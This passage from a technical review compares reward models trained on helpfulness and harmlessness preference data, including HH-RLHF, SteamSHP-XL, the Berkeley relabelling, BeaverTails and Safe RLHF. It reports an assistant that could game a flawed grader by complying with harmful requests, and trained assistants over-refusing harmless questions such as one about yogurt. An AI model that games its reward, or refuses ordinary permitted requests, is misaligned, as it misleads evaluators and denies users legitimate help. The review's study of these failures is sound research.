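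These are cross-accuracies only if SteamSHP-XL never trained on harmlessness labels, and sources differ on that. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, describe its training data as the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) plus HH-RLHF, and don't mention leaving out the harmlessness half. Stanford NLP is more specific on the model's own page, listing SHP and "the helpfulness data" in HH-RLHF, and gives the same description for the smaller SteamSHP-Large. The test results for both models cover 18 Reddit communities and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but not its harmlessness comparisons.

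The sizes of the datasets support the narrower description. SteamSHP's makers had 392,000 training examples available. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that SHP has 385,563 examples, with 90% for training, which is about 347,000. Adding the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's base set gives 391,000. Including the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons as well would give about 433,000. SteamSHP-XL is therefore a helpful-only model, and the only one that Meta tested.

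SHP consists of Reddit posts that ask for something, with pairs of comments in which one was more popular than the other. SteamSHP's developers kept only the pairs in which one comment was at least twice as popular as the other. They note that SHP leaves out posts marked as unsuitable for under-18s and draws on well-moderated communities, so few of the posts can resemble red-team prompts. Reddit users who don't want to answer a question also usually don't comment. The model therefore had little chance to learn that declining a request could be the better response, except from any refusals that were preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

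A preference for answers over refusals would explain much of the 34.2%, but it may not be the only cause. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between a response's length and its reward. By Meta's count, responses average 139 tokens (words or pieces of words) in SHP and 46 in Anthropic's harmlessness data. If SteamSHP-XL learned to prefer longer responses, and if red-teamers tended to mark the longer response as more harmful, the model's accuracy would fall even on pairs without a refusal. A breakdown of its accuracy by type of pair would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published one.

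SteamSHP-XL's 43.8% on Meta's safety comparisons is less dramatic than its score on Anthropic's data, but it depends on the make-up of the test set. If the model guessed on pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses, it would have to rank only about 16% of the mixed pairs, which have one of each, correctly to score 43.8%. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that SteamSHP-XL could favor the unsafe response in mixed pairs about as strongly as its score on Anthropic's data suggests. Meta's examples also average about 800 tokens, while SteamSHP accepts at most 512, so the model may often have received only part of the conversation. That would tend to pull its accuracy towards 50%, and might also explain why it scored just 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness comparisons.

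On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Stanford NLP reports 73.1% accuracy for SteamSHP-XL, while Meta found 66.8%. SteamSHP normally reads both responses at once, but Meta's test required a separate score for each. SteamSHP's makers say that scoring responses separately lowers accuracy by only about 0.6 points on average. Meta may have tested the model on a different selection of comparisons. Meta's dataset includes about 122,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, many more than the 44,000 in the base set, and the later ones are between better responses. An error of six points in either direction would still leave the harmlessness figure far below chance.

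### The Open Assistant model and harmlessness data

The other public reward model in Meta's results comes from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant. Its rankings matched the labels on 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, slightly more than SteamSHP-XL's, and on 68.4% of the harmlessness comparisons, twice SteamSHP-XL's share. It has 435 million parameters, far fewer than SteamSHP-XL, so size can't explain its better score on harmlessness.

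The Open Assistant model's training data can explain its scores if Meta tested the version trained on HH-RLHF, as one would expect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied two Open Assistant reward models with the same architecture. Open Assistant trained the earlier one on comparisons of summaries, of answers based on web searches, and of responses to synthetic instructions. For the later one, it added both halves of HH-RLHF. On the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, the earlier model matched 57% of the labels and the later one 74%.

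Meta doesn't specify which version it used, but it was almost certainly the later model, or one trained on similar data, because an average of 57% over all of HH-RLHF is hard to reconcile with 67.7% on one half and 68.4% on the other. (The 74% is higher than either figure, but Revel and colleagues measured it on pairs that the model had trained on.) If Meta did use one of those models, the Open Assistant model it tested is a mixed model, and its 68.4% is not a counterexample to the pattern seen in SteamSHP-XL's 34.2%.

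The earlier version is the more interesting one for cross-accuracy, because none of its training comparisons came from Anthropic's harmlessness task. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, mark each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted a linear regression:

$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

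Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a text, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each pair, $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how much feature $\tau$ adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and +2.09 in the later one. Before training on HH-RLHF, the model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a comparable harmful one, a modest penalty given that its scores ranged from about −7 to 7. Whether the response refused was a separate feature, so the negative coefficient probably doesn't just reflect lower scores for refusals, although GPT-4's marks are unlikely to separate the features perfectly.

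Revel and colleagues don't split the 57% accuracy into helpfulness and harmlessness, but harmlessness comparisons make up only about a quarter of HH-RLHF. If the earlier model ranked more than about 60% of the helpfulness comparisons correctly, it must have ranked fewer than half of the harmlessness ones correctly. That seems quite likely. Training on ordinary judgements of quality, from summaries and web answers, may be enough to give a reward model a mild preference for the more harmful response to a red-team prompt.

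### Other public models below chance

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested ten public models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF. A reward model based on GPT-J, an older open language model, was right on 66.1% of the base helpfulness comparisons and 45.3% of the harmlessness ones. It seems to have the same problem as SteamSHP-XL, but in a milder form.

But the cleaning changed what the test measures. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the better response in each pair, giving equal weight to helpfulness and harmlessness. From the harmlessness test set of about 2,300 pairs, they removed 903 as toxic and 120 more as vague or empty. GPT-4 disagreed with the original label on 485 of the remaining 1,284 pairs, or 38%. This disagreement must come partly from label noise and partly from the change of criterion, so the 45.3% is not directly comparable to SteamSHP-XL's 34.2%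 on the original labels.

Beaver-7B has the strangest results in the study. It was right on 61.8% of the harmlessness comparisons and only 25.4% of the base helpfulness comparisons, which would suggest a harmless-only model that strongly favors less helpful responses. But it scored 65.7% and 62.1% on the two later batches of helpfulness comparisons. It also did much better on ordinary chat (87.4%) than on safety (29.6%) in *RewardBench*, a general test of reward models.

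Lambert and colleagues built the safety part of that test largely around refusals. The correct choice is to refuse in 490 of its 740 pairs and to answer in the other 250, where the prompt only sounds dangerous. A model that always scored answering above refusing would be right on about a third of the pairs, which is not far from Beaver-7B's score. So the same model appears to penalize helpfulness on one test set and safety on another. Liu and colleagues don't specify which of the Beaver models they used, and a formatting mistake in one of the tests is possible. Even without these problems, one accuracy below 50% is weak evidence of a model's general preferences. The evidence for SteamSHP-XL is stronger because its training data are known and it falls below chance on two independent sets of safety comparisons.

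### SteamSHP as a judge of harmlessness

Researchers have also used SteamSHP to grade other models' responses. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for teaching an assistant new preferences without making it forget the old ones. In one of their tasks, the assistant must respond to HH-RLHF prompts with "a helpful and harmless answer", and they measure success by SteamSHP-XL's score.

SteamSHP-XL is a reasonable, if rough, way to score responses to helpfulness prompts, but it is worse than guessing on red-team prompts, given its 34.2% accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. An assistant that learned to comply with harmful requests could get a higher score and so appear more harmless. The overall result also depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt. Using Meta's accuracies, SteamSHP-XL would agree with about 59% of the labels if a quarter of the comparisons were about harmlessness,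 and with 50.5%, about chance, if half were.

This doesn't necessarily undermine the paper's ranking of methods, since the same grader scored them all and most of HH-RLHF is about helpfulness. But a gain on this measure is at best evidence that responses are more helpful. Liu and colleagues warn against using reward models as graders without checking them first, and SteamSHP's developers had already stated that it doesn't predict which response is less harmful. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, instead graded HH-RLHF responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer general-purpose reward model.

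### Does tension confuse a reward model?

Touvron and colleagues suggest why each of their reward models did best on its own criterion. They write that the tension between being helpful and refusing unsafe requests "may confuse the reward model during training", because a single model must learn both which response is better and which prompts are adversarial. They argue that two separate models have an easier task.

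Their results offer some support for this. The Safety model was right on 71.7% of a set of summary comparisons and 65.2% of SHP's Reddit comparisons, but on only 55–56% of the helpfulness comparisons from chats. It could evidently recognise a good summary or a good forum answer. It may have trained on a few examples of each, but the same is true of helpfulness chats. Its safety training seems to have interfered mainly with judging chat responses, where it may score a cautious answer above a useful one. In an appendix, Meta also plots the two models' scores for responses in the safety test set. Some safe responses have high safety scores and low helpfulness scores, and some unsafe ones have the reverse.

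The Helpfulness model fits the explanation less well. Meta trained it on a mixture that included safety data, which should have confused it, but it still had the highest accuracy of any model on both sets of helpfulness comparisons. It was also within four points of the Safety model on both sets of safety comparisons. A simpler reason for the remaining gaps is that each model was trained on more comparisons of its own kind. To test for confusion, Meta would have needed to compare the two models with a third trained on all the data, and the paper reports no such model. Bai and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and their largest mixed models lost little accuracy.

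GPT-4's results raise a similar doubt. Meta asked it to "choose the best answer" of the two, without mentioning helpfulness or safety. Its choices matched 58.6% of the helpfulness labels and 58.1% of the safety labels, so one judge with one question did about equally well on both, though not very well on either. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests, so the model could have applied a different standard to adversarial prompts without being told to.

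Confusion during training can't explain SteamSHP-XL's low accuracy on harmlessness, which was far below that of any mixed model Meta tested, because it had no harmlessness labels to be confused by. It did badly because it lacked such data. If anything, the comparison with Meta's Helpfulness model suggests that including some safety data prevents the worst failures without obviously reducing helpfulness. SteamSHP-XL also differs from that model in size, starting model and its use of Reddit comments as training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the 37-point difference on harmlessness is due to safety data. Open Assistant's two versions are a closer match, since they share an architecture and most of their training data. Their weight on harmlessness changed from negative to positive once HH-RLHF was included.

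## The Berkeley experiment that relabelled comparisons with the other criterion

In HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons use different kinds of prompts, so a helpful-only model tested on harmlessness comparisons faces both a new criterion and a new kind of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues at Berkeley and MIT separated the two by having a language model relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. Their harmless-only model scored at chance on helpfulness comparisons, whereas Anthropic's had scored far below chance.

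The Berkeley researchers first trained mixed models on the original labels. These models could identify the kind of prompt, and they ranked responses to red-team prompts by harm and responses to ordinary prompts by helpfulness, as Bai and colleagues had suspected of their own mixed models. The researchers give no figures for this. The models were unsuitable for their study because they wanted a reward model that had to combine the two criteria without information about which one applied.

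### Relabelling half of the comparisons

The Berkeley researchers took a random half of the dataset and replaced each helpfulness label with a harmlessness label, and vice versa. To get the new labels, they gave GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, instructions based on Anthropic's and had it explain its reasoning before choosing a response. For harmlessness, it chose the more *harmful* response, as the red-teamers had, and the researchers inverted the answer. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original worker, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the workers.

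The new dataset applied both criteria to both kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Source of helpfulness labels | Source of harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Anthropic's workers | GPT-3.5 |
| Red-team prompt | GPT-3.5 | Anthropic's workers |

According to the paper, the helpful-only model trained on all the comparisons with helpfulness labels, the harmless-only model on all those with harmlessness labels, and the mixed model on everything. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), a later study that reused the data, had about 82,500 comparisons, close to the size of Anthropic's base set. If the Berkeley team relabelled that evenly divided set, GPT-3.5 supplied about half of each model's training labels.

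All three reward models started from Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small number of added ones. The single-criterion models went through their data twice and the mixed model through its larger dataset once, so that all three had roughly the same amount of training.

### At chance on the other criterion

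The helpfulness test used the HH-RLHF test set, labelled with the choices of Anthropic's workers. The safety test used 187 pairs of responses to adversarial prompts, from a collection that Alexander Wei and colleagues published earlier in 2023. Each pair had one response from ChatGPT and one from Claude, and one of the two was safe while the other was harmful.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | Harmful response scored above the safe one |
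|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmless-only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Mixed | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The right-hand column counts mistakes. The helpful-only model preferred the harmful response in 98 of the 187 safety pairs, so its accuracy was 47.6%. The harmless-only model made 7 mistakes on these pairs and the mixed model made 47. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so the helpful-only model's result is consistent with guessing. It is also consistent with a true accuracy of around 42%, which would be a mild preference for harmful responses.

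Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the 52.4% by saying that the harmful responses are generally more "helpful" than a refusal, but that explanation would better fit a much higher figure. Every pair contains a harmful response, so if the helpful-only model had learned that answering beats refusing, it should have preferred that response in most pairs. It may instead have strongly favoured the harmful response on some prompts and the refusal on others, but we can't tell from the total.

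### What training on both kinds of prompt could change

A harmless-only model trained on Anthropic's original labels can apply its preference for responses that say little to ordinary questions, such as one about soup, and pick the worse answer. After the relabelling, the model also trains on ordinary questions labelled for harm. Usually neither response is harmful, so the label depends on small differences or chance, and a cautious non-answer has no regular advantage. The model can learn that declining matters for dangerous requests and hardly matters elsewhere. Its scores on ordinary requests would then have little to do with helpfulness, which is consistent with an accuracy of 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

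Something similar could have happened to the helpful-only model. It trained on responses to red-team prompts that GPT-3.5 had labelled for helpfulness, and GPT-3.5 had learned to refuse some requests. If GPT-3.5 often labelled the refusal as the more helpful response, the training data probably favoured refusals more often than Anthropic's helpfulness data did.

The mixed model's 68.2% also suggests that the two criteria are mostly unrelated on ordinary requests. Those requests had about as many harmlessness labels as helpfulness labels, and the prompt no longer showed which was which. If the two sets of labels had favoured opposite responses, they would have cancelled out and left the mixed model near 50%. Unrelated labels weaken the preference without reversing it. Suppose 75% of helpfulness labels favour the better of two soup recipes and the harmlessness labels are evenly split. The combined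 labels still favour the better recipe 62.5% of the time, so the model ranks the pair the same way, with a smaller gap between the scores.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* tests more directly how far a criterion carries over to new prompts. The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each from the Berkeley data. The criterion matched the kind of prompt in every comparison in one set, as in Anthropic's original data, and in 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of comparisons in the others. They gave their models the criterion for each comparison, so the models only had to learn what each criterion meant. They tried three model designs, all built on fixed representations from Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model.

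Reward models trained only on comparisons whose criterion matched the prompt were 64–68% accurate on matched test comparisons but only 54–55% accurate on mismatched ones, such as a red-team prompt judged for helpfulness. Training on an even mixture of the two raised accuracy on mismatched comparisons to 60–64% and lowered it on matched ones to 61–66%. In the best design, about half of the improvement came from the first 10% of mismatched comparisons, or 3,000 examples.

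Each model is judged by the criterion it was told to use, so these results are not cross-accuracies. They do show that a criterion learned on one kind of prompt transfers poorly to the other. This weakens the idea that a helpful-only model scores badly on harmlessness because it correctly identifies the more helpful response to red-team prompts. But the human labels all come from matched comparisons and the GPT-3.5 labels from mismatched ones, so some of the 5–10 point improvement may come from learning GPT-3.5's labelling preferences. The experiment cannot separate that effect from learning about new prompts.

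### Other differences from Anthropic's experiment

The Berkeley team published no results for single-criterion models trained on the original labels, so its results don't isolate the effect of the relabelling. The comparison is instead with Anthropic's models, which differed in several other ways.

The reward models themselves are probably not the main reason the Berkeley results differ from Anthropic's. Llama-2-7B is well within the range of sizes Anthropic tested. Anthropic's preference model pretraining should have made a harmless-only model better at judging helpfulness, yet the Berkeley model did better without it. Light training doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the helpful-only model's 72.6% on helpfulness comparisons is about what Anthropic's largest models achieved with a similar amount of data.

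The labeller is a more serious rival explanation. The list of examples of harm given to GPT-3.5 included "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses. To the extent that GPT-3.5 followed this list, some of its harmlessness labels favoured the more helpful response, and that alone would raise the harmless-only model's score on helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers judging harmlessness on the same ordinary requests might have preferred the more cautious response more often. The relabelling therefore changed both the prompts that each criterion covered and the labeller.

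For the helpful-only model, the test pairs matter most. Unlike Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the 187 safety pairs always set a safe response against a harmful one, with one response from ChatGPT and the other from Claude. If one of the two wrote most of the safe responses, a reward model could appear to favour safety, or harm, because of how it scored that chatbot's style. So the 47.6% can't be compared directly with the 34.2% that SteamSHP-XL scored on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The 49.5% is easier to compare with Anthropic's result because it comes from the same kind of helpfulness comparison, with the same kind of human label.

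### Hidden context and the Borda count

The mixed model is the one that interested Siththaranjan and colleagues most. For this model the criterion is hidden context, a term that also covers such things as who the annotator was or whether they were tired. Write $u(a,z)$ for the value of response $a$ under hidden context $z$. The model then only ever learns from the averaged probabilities

$$p(a,b) = \sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{1}\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

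where $P(z)$ is how often context $z$ occurs and ties count as a half. If helpfulness and harmlessness each supply half of the labels and disagree about a pair, $p(a,b)$ is 50%.

What does a reward model do with such labels? Training with the usual loss settles where a small change in any score no longer helps. With enough data and all pairs equally common, that means

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a,c)$$

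for every response $a$. (Both sums run over all the responses, and each response's contest with itself counts as a half.) The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for $a$ and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since the left side rises with $r(a)$ in the same way for every response, a response with more wins must have a higher score. Its average rate of winning against the others is its Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in this way, so the model ranks responses by Borda count.

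The earlier request about the neighbour's back door could have three responses, with an equal number of labels for each criterion. On helpfulness, the lock instructions come first, then a polite refusal that suggests ringing the neighbour, then a curt refusal. On harmlessness, the polite refusal comes first, then the curt one, then the instructions.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Score after training |
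|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 50% and 100% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Lock instructions | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 50% and 0% | 0.25 | −0.76 |

The labels are evenly split between the lock instructions and the polite refusal. But the trained model scores the polite refusal 0.76 points higher, a predicted preference of 68%, because it also beats the curt refusal on both criteria. If we replace the curt refusal with advice to smash a window, the lock instructions move into first place, even though the two original responses and people's judgments of them are the same. The new advice is more useful than refusing, but less useful and more harmful than the lock instructions. A mixed model's choice between complying and refusing can therefore depend on which other responses were in the training data.

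Other researchers have since proved the result again, including in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the result may fail if some pairs are more common than others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real reward models are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, which makes the rule harder to see in practice. HH-RLHF is far from the ideal case. A typical comparison offers just two responses to a conversation that occurs once, so any Borda-like averaging has to happen inside the network, across similar prompts. The theorem makes the mixed model's 25.1% easier to understand but doesn't predict it.

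A Borda count also gives each label one vote regardless of how much better the preferred response is, so a slight gain in usefulness counts as much as a large reduction in danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their example, one response is always worth 0. The other is worth 3 in half of cases and −1 in the rest in the first version, and 1 and −3 in the second version. That response is better on average in the first version and worse in the second, but the labels split 50–50 in both.

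*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far RLHF can fall short when the hidden context is the person choosing. It takes the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value RLHF achieves, in the worst case. If $\beta$ measures how closely people's choices follow their values, this ratio can reach at least about $\beta$. When the assistant has to stay close to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially in $\beta$, or without limit under some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. These results are worst cases and do not estimate the ratio for HH-RLHF.

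### Measuring the disagreement

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version it outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. A response that does well on one criterion and badly on the other should get a large $\sigma$. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed scores. In both, the share of the variation that the visible text explains is

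$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

With the first version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the combined data. With the second version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values depend on the version, but in both, $r^2$ is highest for helpfulness alone and lowest for the combined data. This is evidence that the criteria disagree, and it doesn't rely on testing a model on unfamiliar prompts.

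An $r^2$ of 0.53 is roughly what two unrelated criteria would produce, so it is not evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are opposed. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of a response have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, and each criterion applies half the time. The average of the two scores then accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation, which gives an $r^2$ of 0 for perfectly opposed criteria, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. Label noise lowers the figure further. The criteria could still be strongly opposed on red-team prompts if they mostly agree elsewhere.

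The measure's formula compares the scores of all responses, but training only compares responses to the same prompt, so the training data don't determine part of the variation in scores. The measure may also fail to distinguish indifference from disagreement, because labels can split evenly both when two responses are equally good and when people disagree sharply about them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that the training loss ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike.

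The spread did help with safety. The researchers ranked responses by a low point in their range of scores instead of the average, which penalises responses whose scores vary widely across criteria. In the version with ten fixed scores, the share of safety pairs in which the harmful response ranked higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. In the other version, that share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and helpfulness accuracy dropped by two points. This suggests that the criteria conflict less on ordinary requests, since otherwise the penalty should have changed many of those rankings too and probably reduced accuracy further.

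## Datasets that judge helpfulness and harm on the same responses

No pair of responses in HH-RLHF has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label, because Anthropic collected the two kinds of comparison in separate tasks. The Berkeley relabelling applied both criteria to both kinds of prompt, but each pair still had only one label. Counting how often the criteria favour different responses requires pairs that people have judged separately for helpfulness and harm, which a group at Peking University began publishing in 2023.

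### Two rankings of the same responses

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe BeaverTails, which they believe is the first dataset to rank the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts are mainly the opening questions of red-team conversations. Alpaca-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, wrote several responses to each prompt. The larger of the dataset's two releases has 16,851 prompts and 361,903 comparisons for each criterion.

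More than 70 annotators worked in two stages. They first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then saw the responses to a prompt side by side, with the safety marks, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking covers quality, clarity and relevance, and is meant to be "independent of the harmlessness" of the response. Accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine, for example, count as both helpful and extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one.

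These rules settle how to judge refusals on helpfulness, which Anthropic's instructions left partly open. Anthropic told its helpfulness workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so a refusal could win on helpfulness. In BeaverTails, a refusal should usually lose to a competent answer on helpfulness and must beat an unsafe answer on harmlessness. Opposite labels on such a pair follow almost directly from these definitions, so they don't show that people using their own definition of "helpful" would choose the methamphetamine recipe.

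Judgements about harm may also have influenced the helpfulness ranking despite the instruction, because the same annotator gave both rankings and could see the safety marks.

Annotators agreed on 81.7% of the safety marks but on only 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness ones. The two comparison rates are no better than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, so asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately evidently doesn't guarantee consistent labels.

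In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure over three rounds of training an assistant called Beaver. Their annotators agreed more often, on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of harmlessness comparisons. They also labelled a single overall preference for the first round's responses, and agreed on 61.7% of those comparisons. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

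Annotators who answer a single question have to weigh usefulness against harm, and they probably weigh them differently. The lower agreement is therefore some evidence that the two criteria conflict on these pairs, although a vaguer question could lower agreement without any conflict. The group's public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, also has separate labels for the more helpful response and the safer response in each pair.

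### A reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues trained two models on the same pairs of responses. Their reward model learned from the helpfulness labels, which makes it a helpful-only model. Their cost model learned from the harm labels and works like a harmless-only model with the sign reversed, since a higher cost means a more harmful response. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(C(x,y^-) - C(x,y^+)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(s^- C(x,y^-)\big) + \ln \sigma\big(s^+ C(x,y^+)\big)\big]$$

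where $C$ is the cost, $y^-$ the more harmful response and $y^+$ the less harmful one. The numbers $s^-$ and $s^+$ are 1 if the response in question is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The part with the difference of costs is the usual comparison loss. The rest pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe responses below it. Ordinary reward scores have no such fixed point, and the researchers needed one so that they could train the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit.

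The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data from each round. For the last column, the researchers trained and tested new models on a balanced mixture of all three rounds.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: rank by helpfulness | 78.1 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Cost model: rank by harm | 74.5 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Cost model: tell safe from unsafe | 95.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 85.8 |

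The two models are about equally accurate on the criteria they were trained on, so neither criterion is much harder to learn on these data. The cost model, like the annotators, is better at recognising an unsafe response than at deciding which of two responses is more harmful.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% with Alpaca to 2.5% with the final assistant. Human evaluators also rated the final assistant well above Alpaca on helpfulness. Since both improved, helpfulness and harmlessness can't be exact opposites on these prompts. But Alpaca was a weak model with room to improve on both, so these gains are only weak evidence of how much the two criteria conflict when both responses are already good.

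### Cross-accuracy and the share of opposite labels

Because every pair has both labels, one could easily measure cross-accuracy by running the reward model on the harm labels and the cost model on the helpfulness labels. Dai and colleagues report only each model's accuracy on its own labels, and nobody seems to have published the cross-accuracies.

The labels alone would give a useful reference point. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which the helpfulness label favours one response and the harmlessness label favours the other. A perfect helpful-only model ranks every pair as its helpfulness label does. On the harmlessness test it is right where the labels agree and wrong where they differ, so

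$$\text{cross-accuracy of a perfect model} = 1 - d$$

For example, if 30% of pairs have opposite labels, the perfect helpful-only model and the perfect harmless-only model both have a cross-accuracy of 70%, because $d$ is the same in both directions. If two real models had very different cross-accuracies on the same pairs, the difference would have to come from their mistakes.

No published figure for $d$ seems to exist either, for BeaverTails or for PKU-SafeRLHF, though anyone could count it in the public data. Dai and colleagues do give the number of pairs by the safety of the two responses:

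| Round | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 (41%) | 4,837 (15%) | 13,687 (44%) |
| 2 | 18,786 (62%) | 5,398 (18%) | 6,339 (21%) |
| 3 | 27,639 (83%) | 3,688 (11%) | 1,973 (6%) |

Only 15% of the first round's pairs had one safe and one unsafe response. About half of the responses in these pairs were unsafe, so if safety had varied at random between responses to the same prompt, about half of the pairs would have been mixed. Whether Alpaca wrote something harmful evidently depended mostly on the prompt.

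Mixed pairs could account for only part of a very low cross-accuracy. SteamSHP-XL, the helpful-only model that Meta tested, matched the labels on 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. For a perfect helpful-only model to score that low on the Peking group's data, about 66% of the pairs would need opposite helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Mixed pairs make up 15% of the three rounds combined. Even if all of them had opposite labels, about 60% of the remaining pairs would need them too.

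Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict when both responses are unsafe. If both explain how to make a drug, the more detailed one is probably both more helpful and more harmful. It is harder to see why the criteria would conflict so often when both responses are safe, as they are in 62% of pairs. More than a quarter of the prompts in each round had nothing to do with safety. A request for three tips on staying healthy, for example, gives an annotator little reason to call either response harmful.

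Label noise pulls the share of pairs with opposite labels towards 50%, so any count of them has to allow for it. If the criteria always favoured opposite responses and annotators made independent mistakes at the rates implied by 69.0% and 66.5% agreement, only about 68% of the pairs would have opposite labels. A share of 60% would therefore indicate a stronger conflict than it appears to, and a share of 50% would suggest no relation.

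The closest published measure of how these models score on the other kind of comparison comes from a general reward-model benchmark, where most safety pairs compare a refusal with an answer. The first-round reward model scored 29.4% on safety, close to the score from always preferring the answer, while the cost model scored 81.8%. The reward model's low score is expected, since the annotators who labeled its training data were supposed to ignore harm.

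On the benchmark's ordinary chat pairs, by contrast, where the preferred response is the better answer, the reward model scored 81.8% and the cost model 61.7%. The cost model had learned to rank responses by harm, but it still had a weak preference for better answers. This may be because it had trained on some ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones, unlike the harmless-only models in Anthropic's experiment, although the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

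### Two HH-RLHF reward models on the same responses

If the labels of people are missing, one can at least compare the rankings of models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this in a paper about MAESTRO, a method for training one assistant to follow a stated balance between goals. A user might write "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before a question. In training, the assistant's reward is

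$$r = w_{\text{harm}}\, r_{\text{harm}} + w_{\text{help}}\, r_{\text{help}}$$

with the two weights taken from the instruction. The scores $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{help}}$ come from small reward models based on GPT-2, one trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and the other on the helpfulness half. The researchers used the same two models with prompts from HH-RLHF and with prompts from BeaverTails. The BeaverTails labels played no part in these scores.

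Before training the assistant for either goal, Lee and colleagues had it write responses to test prompts and scored them with both the helpful-only and harmless-only models. The two models ranked pairs of responses in the same order only 26.0% of the time on HH-RLHF and 26.1% on BeaverTails, whereas unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time. If the harmless-only model's rankings were used as labels, the helpful-only model would have a cross-accuracy of about 26%.

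The two models' preferences were strongly opposed, but each model had seen only one half of HH-RLHF. The 26% agreement may also overstate how much they disagree about responses to the same prompt. The rank correlation between their scores was about −0.65, which would produce almost exactly 26% agreement if the pairs were drawn from the whole pool of responses, including responses to different prompts. Reward models are never trained to compare responses to different prompts, so some of the opposition may reflect how each model scores different kinds of question.

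When the harmlessness weight was high, assistants trained on HH-RLHF prompts began refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmless-only model rewarded these refusals, but another harmlessness model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised them.

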